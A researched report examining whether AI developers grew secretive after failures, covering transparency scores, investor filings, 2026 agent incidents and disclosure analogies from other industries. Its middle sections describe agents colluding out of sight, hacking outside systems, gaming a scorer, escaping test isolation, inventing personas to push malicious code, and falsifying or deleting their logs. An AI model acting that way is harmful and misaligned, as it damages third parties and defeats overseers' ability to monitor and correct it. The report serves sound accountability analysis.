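### Did the companies that failed become more secretive?

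The table compares the companies that took part in both 2024 and 2025, plus xAI. The last three columns show the share of available points each company earned on three topics in 2025.

| Company | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 85 or less | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
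| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Among the six companies whose scores fell, Google and OpenAI had the most conspicuous product failures between the start of 2024 and the spring of 2025. They lost an average of 10 points, while the other four lost an average of 18. If public failures made companies secretive, the companies with the worst failures should have lost the most. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came only weeks before the researchers began gathering information, and OpenAI responded to it by announcing more of its changes.

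Meta's history doesn't fit the theory any better. In the index's first edition, published in October 2023, 11 months after Meta withdrew Galactica, Meta had the highest score of the six companies that the index has covered every year. By 2025 it had the lowest. If Galactica had made Meta secretive in general, the effect should have been visible in the first edition.

xAI had plenty of public failures, but nobody can tell from the index whether they changed its behaviour, because it had no earlier score. Its best topic was the rules for its model's behaviour, where it earned three of the four points. One of those four points is for publishing a system prompt, which xAI had started to do after the "white genocide" replies. A failure may therefore have made xAI slightly more open on this topic while it stayed almost silent about everything else.

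Six companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and they aren't a random sample, since the falls in the table leave out companies that improved. IBM, for example, beat the previous record of 85, so it must have gained at least 10 points. The comparison rules out a simple rule that companies become less transparent after they fail, but there could still be a smaller effect.

### What companies keep to themselves

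The topics on which a company stays silent are better evidence of its motives than its total transparency score. A company is likely to hide its risks and bad test results if it fears embarrassment, and its data, computing power and methods if it fears competitors.

OpenAI and Anthropic look much more like companies that fear competitors. Neither earned any points for computing power, but both earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safeguards. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about computing power because they have invested so much in it and see it as an advantage over their rivals. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of these lawsuits.

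Meta did the opposite, earning three-quarters of the points for basic facts about its model, which are hard to hide after an open-weight release, but none for safeguards and only 20% for risks. Mistral and xAI revealed hardly anything on either subject, so their scores don't help separate the two motives.

Companies across the industry are also much more willing to publicize their models' abilities than to admit problems. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good test results attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue. Companies therefore probably keep some information private because they fear bad results, but they can have that fear without ever having failed in public.

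Competition can also make companies more open. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for companies that serve both businesses and the public. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask for documents. However, the three best scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, aren't among the leading developers of the most powerful models and may have fewer secrets to protect. Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39.

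### The safety index of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, but it measures more than transparency. A panel of experts grades nine companies on their safety practices, the harm their products do and the information they share. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the three that failed.

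Information sharing was one of the leading companies' better categories. Three companies got a B- or higher for it, while the other six got a D+ or lower. No company got higher than a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns threats to humanity's survival, so the best companies are apparently better at telling people about their work than at preparing for the worst outcomes.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth in an index that grades companies on harm as well as openness. xAI's fall followed the scandal over sexualised images, but the images could have lowered its rank even if the company had become no more secretive. Meta rose despite keeping the weights of its new main model private. Overall ranks in this index are therefore a poor test of whether failures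 cause secrecy.

Most worryingly, the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. A company can become less careful while staying open about it, by publishing a good account of its safety policy in which it announces that the policy is now weaker.

### What companies tell investors

Two studies have compared records of AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the SEC, the American stock market regulator.

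Allmendinger and colleagues, whose results on changes over time came up earlier, collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They had language models sort the incidents and the warnings into 24 kinds of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after:

- In 50.0% of cases, the company never disclosed that kind of risk.
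- In 44.5%, it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident.
- In 5.2%, it disclosed the risk only afterwards.
- In 0.4%, it disclosed the risk beforehand and then dropped the warning.

This is a lenient test, because a general sentence about a company's AI can count as a warning. Even so, companies disclosed the relevant risk for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, compared with 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws. Tesla had warned investors about the relevant kind of risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%.

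Warnings written before an incident rarely became much more informative afterwards. Companies left 45% of them unchanged and revised another 44% without adding anything about the relevant risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had already led to an incident.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, set a harder test. They asked whether an investor could identify a particular incident from the company's filings over the following 12 months. They traced 307 incidents at 21 companies:

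| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about the technology or the harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 194 of the 278 cases, it matched either the technology or the harm but not both. The few incidents that investors could identify from the filings mostly involved large losses or legal trouble. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell houses. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with its Cruise vehicles. Investors could identify none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

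That doesn't mean the companies concealed 300 incidents. They have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single wrong answer from a chatbot may be trivial to a company as large as Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla also didn't search company blogs, so they wouldn't have counted explanations posted there, such as Google's for Gemini's pictures and AI Overviews. The incidents were already public, or they couldn't have been in the database.

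Filings are better evidence of how little a general warning reveals. A company can say that its AI "may" cause harm when it already has, and readers can't tell. The proportion of S&P 500 companies that named AI as an important risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching rise in disclosures about particular incidents, although with only seven cases they could have detected only a large change. The two studies also share some incidents and companies, so they don't fully confirm each other.

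Companies were telling investors more about AI risks while their transparency scores fell, which makes it harder to argue that they became more secretive about everything. One likely reason for the difference is that leaving a risk out of a filing can have legal consequences, whereas answering the transparency index's questions is voluntary.

### DeepMind's papers and the pressure of competition

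Competition is the main rival explanation for the decline. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish their research. Current and former researchers said that it was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months and was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look bad.

Competition can easily explain the six-month delay. The delay gives Google time to use a discovery before its rivals can copy it, but it doesn't spare the company embarrassment, because an embarrassing paper is just as embarrassing six months later.

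The reluctance to criticise Gemini is harder to classify. Google may have feared another humiliation like the one over Gemini's pictures, or losing customers to OpenAI. These fears are closely related, because a bad result does more damage when customers can easily switch to another chatbot. In the worked example's terms, competition raises the loss from a public failure and reduces the value of openness. Both changes push a company towards secrecy, and the first would do so even if the company had never failed.

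The timing suggests that competition was the main cause. The report appeared more than a year after the trouble with Gemini's pictures, when Google was struggling to catch up with OpenAI. The restrictions also covered promising research, not just unflattering research. But the evidence comes from anonymous researchers, and nobody has published the internal discussions that would show what worried Google's managers.

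European law probably didn't cause the fall in transparency scores. Wan and colleagues think it had little effect on the 2025 edition, because the European Union published its detailed code of practice while they were collecting answers. It may raise later scores, since the law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Copyright law has probably lowered scores so far, because developers who disclose their training data risk lawsuits like the one Anthropic settled.

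The gap between IBM and xAI is a serious objection to blaming competition. They work in the same industry but scored 95 and 14, so Wan and colleagues concluded that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But OpenAI or Google might lose more by doing so, because IBM isn't trying to build the most powerful model and its rivals have less to gain from copying it.

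Competition best explains most of the secrecy about computing power and research methods, and copyright lawsuits add to the secrecy about training data. Fear of embarrassment better explains the secrecy about unpublished risk tests and about papers that made Gemini look bad. A company's own public failures explain much narrower changes, such as Meta's decision to release LLaMA without a demo.

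## Have failures moved from public launches into private testing?

Some of the most serious AI failures of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their models. Agents broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, and in several cases the public heard about it from someone other than the developer. Chatbots and image tools also kept embarrassing their developers after release, so private failures haven't simply replaced public ones. Nobody outside the companies knows how common the private failures are.

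### How testing moves failures out of sight

If a developer tests a model for longer before release, it should see more of the model's failures and the public should see fewer. This shift from public failures to private ones is called displacement. Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, and users will eventually notice half of those that remain at launch. If the developer finds and fixes 20 faults, 80 remain and users notice 40. If it finds and fixes 70, 30 remain and users notice 15. Users are much better off in the second case, but outsiders depend on the developer to tell them about most of the faults.

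The example assumes that a failure during a test harms nobody. That was nearly true of Galactica and Bard, because a false answer during a test misleads only the tester. An agent can act on other people's computers, so a test can do damage if the developer doesn't isolate it properly. Developers also test agents under riskier conditions than they allow customers. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI ran its July tests without the systems that normally review and block risky activity, because it wanted to see how far the agents could go.

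Careful testing explains why some failures stay private, though OpenAI would have tested its new models before release even if no chatbot had ever embarrassed the company. The private failures became dangerous mainly because the models could now break into computers. Public failures also continued, such as the sexualised images that people made with Grok early in 2026.

Private failures were common before the scandals of that summer. In May METR published a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, such as by making up results or hiding what they had done. The four companies had given METR their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information,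 so they were willing to let an outsider describe some of their private failures before one of them became front-page news.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that these agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

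The investigators disagree about why the agents did it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents, describes three explanations. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that most of the agents involved were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI reported that most already had the right answers but wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they got them.

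All three explanations suggest that the test itself was part of the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the discussion on the agents' board was about those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the things the company examined. But the test can't be the whole explanation, because some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. Others joined in after writing that it was outside their task.

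OpenAI had several warnings. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet, and the company later admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signals. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleges in its lawsuit that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but that OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. On 4 July the agents' activity caused a breakdown in OpenAI's systems. The company made repairs and, according to the lawsuit, resumed testing three days later.

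For more than six weeks, OpenAI had a failure that hardly anyone else could see. If a public chatbot had misbehaved for that long, users would have posted screenshots and journalists would have asked questions. OpenAI's managers would have had to stop the tests without that pressure. Moving failures into private testing therefore has a serious drawback, because a developer sees more failures in private but has less reason to act on each one.

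The failure was hard to understand even with access to the records. METR's three investigators didn't have time to read the long transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the model's main fault was accepting the agents' explanations too readily. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, his colleague Ajeya Cotra said the team learned only on its last day at OpenAI how the agents had organised themselves. The agents had also found ways to falsify or delete their transcripts. A developer that wants to report every private failure may therefore struggle to find them all.

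### One testing company, four developers

Developers sometimes hire other companies to run their tests. One of these, Irregular, ran security tests in which models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular meant the tests to be simulations, but a setup mistake gave the models access to the real internet.

Irregular says it told the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, Meta disclosed one on 5 August, and OpenAI's part was public by the end of August. Google confirmed three more on 18 September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

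Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that people misunderstood these announcements. The four break-ins had the same cause, so they are better evidence of how developers supervise a supplier than of how capable the models had become. They would have shown how capable the models were if four developers had lost control independently. Disclosing the cases piecemeal encouraged the misunderstanding. If the four companies had made a joint announcement in early August, readers would have known from the start that the cases were related.

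Anthropic gradually discovered that the models' behaviour still mattered. In July it blamed its cases mainly on the test, not the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. When Anthropic repeated the tests, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. One research model had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. Anthropic also found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed.

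Anthropic's July account was therefore incomplete and somewhat too favorable to its models, although nothing suggests that the company was hiding anything. Companies that disclose quickly risk such errors. Google had seven more weeks to investigate, but during that time the public did not know that Gemini had broken into anyone's systems.

### A health portal, fake identities and a false tip

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed non-public files, though the Australian government said it reached no personal information. OpenAI discovered this in August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and told Australia on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident two weeks later. OpenAI's Chris Lehane admitted that the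 company should have been much faster, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* counted 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email, but OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for most of that time. It discovered the break-in sometime in August and told Australia between 10 and 40 days later, depending on the exact date of discovery. Only the delay after the discovery could have been secrecy, since the delay before it was a failure of monitoring, and so of care.

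In late July, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during tests of advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. When someone challenged the agent, it edited the record to make its actions look harmless.

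The institute published its findings by the end of September. On 23 October, Anthropic released its own review of the worst case and said that Mythos 5 had been very hard to stop, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a stranger case. On 18 July, it had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

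### What outsiders found for themselves

Agents that use the internet can leave traces on other people's websites. Transluce, a non-profit research group, looked for such traces in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security problems. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents. The activity went back to at least 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident, and there was weaker evidence of activity in November 2025.

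On three occasions in May and June, agents tried to hack the websites that held the data they wanted. They were doing ordinary research, such as looking up statistics, and had no instructions to test anyone's security. None of the attempts seems to have worked. Transluce linked two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, but it couldn't be certain who ran the earliest ones. It thought the agents might have learned this behaviour during training. Its evidence was consistent with that but didn't prove it.

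Other outsiders also got there before OpenAI's announcements:

- Early September: Researchers revealed that agents had left about 18,000 posts on a German volunteer wiki.
- Late September: Transluce told OpenAI that agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways, and OpenAI confirmed part of this.
- Autumn: An independent researcher linked more than 16,000 scans of a United Nations statistics site to agents that were probably OpenAI's.

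The researchers who found the wiki posts believe OpenAI had noticed them earlier and kept quiet, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) describes the exchange over the government sites. The United Nations case is the weakest of the three because the information was public and OpenAI was still reviewing the findings when TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* appeared.

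Some of the findings were less alarming than they first sounded. In a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported crude, failed attempts to hack two government sites, but found no case in which agents had obtained private information. Such behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a report that models from xAI and two Chinese developers tried to get around website restrictions while someone was running public benchmarks on them.

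Outsiders can find only the failures that leave traces on the public internet. They would never have found one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent failed to get some earnings data, made up nine numbers and claimed to have copied them from a chart.

### Who told the public first?

The table gives the dates for eight incidents, taken from Avcioglu, the Associated Press, Constantin, The Straits Times, Cable and colleagues, and Lemieux and Abouzeid. A dash means these sources give no date.

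| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found out | Notice to those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | – | – | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| Claude breaks into three organisations in Irregular's tests | Spring | Late July | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
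| A Meta model breaks into a company in an Irregular test | Spring | Late July | – | Meta, 5 August |
| Gemini breaks into three companies in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | – | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| Agents take unauthorised actions in British government tests | 25–28 July | – | – | UK AI Security Institute, by the end of September |
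| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | – | – | Anthropic, 9 October |

The developer told the public first in four of the eight cases, and in one of those a newspaper had already asked about the failure. The table can't show how often developers volunteer their failures, because it leaves out every failure that nobody has disclosed.

OpenAI disclosed fastest when it had the least choice. It publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack two days after detecting suspicious activity, but by then Hugging Face had already announced that an unknown AI agent had broken in. Australia hadn't noticed its break-in, and OpenAI took much longer to disclose it. As far as anyone knows, Google's victims hadn't noticed either. Two or three cases could easily be a coincidence, but the pattern fits the earlier worked example, in which hiding a flaw is more attractive when others are unlikely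 to discover it.

Anthropic's July disclosure fits that pattern less well. It came within days of Irregular's warning and without any known threat of exposure. However, Irregular had told three other developers about the same problem, so Anthropic may have expected the news to come out.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider a problem. Many weren't yet public. The number came from unnamed sources and covers a wide range of behaviour, including failed attempts to get around safeguards and tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents weren't known to have harmed anyone, so the number isn't a count of attacks like the Hugging Face one.

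A large developer can reach such a number without its models misbehaving often. According to Axios' sources, companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't solve without escaping its isolated environment, and found that the model tried to escape 1.5% of the time. At that rate, 100,000 similar tests would produce 1,500 incidents.

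The failure rate in private testing depends heavily on what testers count and how they test. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and eventually identified four break-ins at outside organisations, or about one in 35,000 runs. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8%, but it also counted less serious actions and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Neither figure is a good guide to how Claude behaves for an ordinary user. The first does show why more testing isn't automatically safer, because a developer that doubles the number of risky tests without isolating them better should expect about twice as many break-ins.

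OpenAI's totals kept growing through the autumn. By 1 October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The company stressed in Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* that this didn't mean the agents had breached 100 organisations, since some notices only told people about possible problems to look into. OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected this to take months. The search may miss some activity because the agents had tried to erase the traces of some of their visits to government sites, according to the security firm Asymmetric Security.

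### Pauses, monitoring and a shelved model

OpenAI became more careful after July. It limited its agents' access to the internet, isolated its tests better and began monitoring more of the agents' written reasoning. It also planned to pause activity when staff couldn't quickly explain a security alert. In August it moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its main systems to security work, according to a Reuters source cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*.

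The same report describes years of warnings from OpenAI's staff about weak internal security, some of which had reached the board. The staff worried mainly about people stealing secrets, not about agents escaping, but they had also complained that researchers changed testing tools without proper security checks. After years of such warnings, the large transfer of engineers came within weeks of the attack, which is fairly good evidence that the public failure made a difference.

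OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It is easier to design a monitor for a failure that has already happened, so a better test came on 20 September, when an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had become much better at noticing problems than it had been in May, but the automatic shutdown failed, and training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

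Five days later OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and suspended their access to tools. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. California alleges that the September pause lasted five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. Five days might be long enough to repair a broken shutdown switch, but it is hardly long enough to solve the wider problem. Outsiders couldn't check what OpenAI had fixed.

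A delayed product is more convincing evidence. On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. The company admitted that the model was much better at completing tasks, so it was holding back something customers would have wanted. Competition doesn't easily explain the delay, because rivals gain when a company withholds its best model. Fear of another scandal could explain it, and so could the test results. OpenAI might have released a model with the same results in the past, but nobody outside the company can check.

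Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also asked an independent safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Halting the tests protected other people's computers, but during the halt Anthropic learned less about what its models could do.

### Unusually frank or suspiciously late?

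OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot of damaging information about themselves. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face covers the agents' attack on the company's own infrastructure, the warnings it missed and its plans for improvement. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Some of the disclosed incidents had no outside victim who could have complained. In one, a model wrote itself instructions to adopt a persona free of a chatbot's usual roles.

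Some people praised OpenAI for its first announcement about Hugging Face. But David Krueger, who founded a group that campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, said he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. He is right that disclosure doesn't repair anything, but scorning it might lead developers to disclose less, as Goldman feared after the headlines about Claude and blackmail.

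A stronger complaint is about what the companies left out. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, while METR's quotes a good deal. OpenAI also excluded the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems from METR's remit. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this attack was probably more important than the part METR studied. Readers have only OpenAI's account of it.

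The timing of OpenAI's disclosures is also hard to defend. On 16 October it disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical". It didn't discover or disclose those two until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). When California demanded information, the company sent a 14-page letter about matters that were already public, according to the state's lawsuit. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has. The break-ins at Irregular's clients support that objection, but they don't excuse the delays.

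OpenAI gave a detailed account of an attack that Hugging Face had already announced, but was slower to disclose cases that outsiders hadn't noticed. Part of the delay has an innocent explanation, since a company investigates a well-known attack first and may need months to search its records for others. But that doesn't explain why Australia had to wait to hear about the break-in after OpenAI had found it, or why Google disclosed nothing until a newspaper asked.

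OpenAI warned that its reports can't be read as failure rates, and the same is true of the registry of agent incidents mentioned earlier. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that only one of the sources they studied, the UK AI Security Institute, had published incident and run counts from which a rate could be calculated. Without such figures, a month with few reported failures could mean that a developer has fixed its agents, run fewer tests or stopped reporting failures.

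## What makes companies respond with both care and openness?

Companies tend to fix a problem when someone independent measures it and publishes results that identify them by name. They are more likely to volunteer what they know when reporting a failure harms them less than being caught hiding it. Few interventions encourage companies to do both. The best evidence comes from studies that compare organisations under pressure with similar ones that weren't, and most of it is from outside AI.

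### Naming companies in an audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their study, *Gender Shades*, to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that December, and published it with the companies' names two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos.

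| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
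| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The companies named in the audit improved most where it had criticised them. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already very low, fell by at most 0.3 points. IBM released its new version after 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190 days.

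The comparison has a serious gap, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. But the named companies changed quickly and in ways that closely matched the criticism, so the audit probably caused at least some of the changes.

The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft treated different groups most equally in gender classification, the task that public audits had tested. Companies may therefore fix faults in the task that embarrassed them and leave similar ones in other tasks. A US government study of 189 face recognition programs found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

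The audit did less to make the companies open. IBM repeated the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. The companies credited better training data for their progress but gave few details about it, so outsiders still had to run their own test to learn how accurate the programs were.

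### Safety records in front of investors

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring SEC-registered mine owners to list their safety violations in their financial reports. The government had published the same records on a public website since 2000, so a determined investor could already have found them.

The new rule still seems to have made mines safer. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners didn't. Relative to the other mines, injuries fell by 13% and citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11%.

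Christensen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that outrage over the disaster would have caused these changes without the new rule. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the previous decade. They had also reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that came after similar accidents but applied to every mine.

The extra safety had a small cost. In coal mines, the researchers measured it at about 0.9%, which they describe in one place as lost output per hour of work and in another as extra labour costs relative to revenue.

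Investors probably provided some of the pressure. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, the same law requires most of these companies to announce it within four business days. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% after such announcements, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. Investors reacted less to violations that appeared only on the government's website.

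A mining company couldn't escape this pressure by keeping quiet, because government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year. Companies report injuries themselves, so some of that fall could be under-reporting, but the inspectors wrote the citations. AI developers have no such inspectors. Their filings contain mostly general warnings, which are much less useful than a list of violations. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a similar problem in cybersecurity. Companies' warnings used to be associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their risk.

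### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Publishing results can also backfire. New York began publishing heart bypass death rates by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992, when Pennsylvania introduced similar "report cards". *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994.

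After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states performed bypasses on healthier patients, who had needed about 4–5% less hospital care in the year before the operation, relative to the trend in other states. Heart attack patients in general hadn't become healthier, so the surgeons must have been choosing healthier ones for surgery. Bypass operations increased, but only among less ill patients.

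Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%. Some very ill patients benefited from moving to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

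The states had tried to prevent this by adjusting the death rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the statisticians' data, and turning away a risky patient improves the surgeon's score even though the surgeon operates no better. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass operations.

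Other studies of public reporting are more favourable. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 27 studies and found mostly positive effects. Combined results from the ten studies with suitable figures on deaths suggested that public reporting reduced the risk of death by 15%. But the results varied a lot, and about half of the 27 studies only compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began. Heart surgery was getting safer across the United States during this period, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

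Raw figures can be misleading, as one study in the review shows. After a procedure to open blocked arteries, 0.83% of patients died in hospital in New York, which published its results, compared with 1.54% in Michigan, which didn't require publication. There was no significant difference after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

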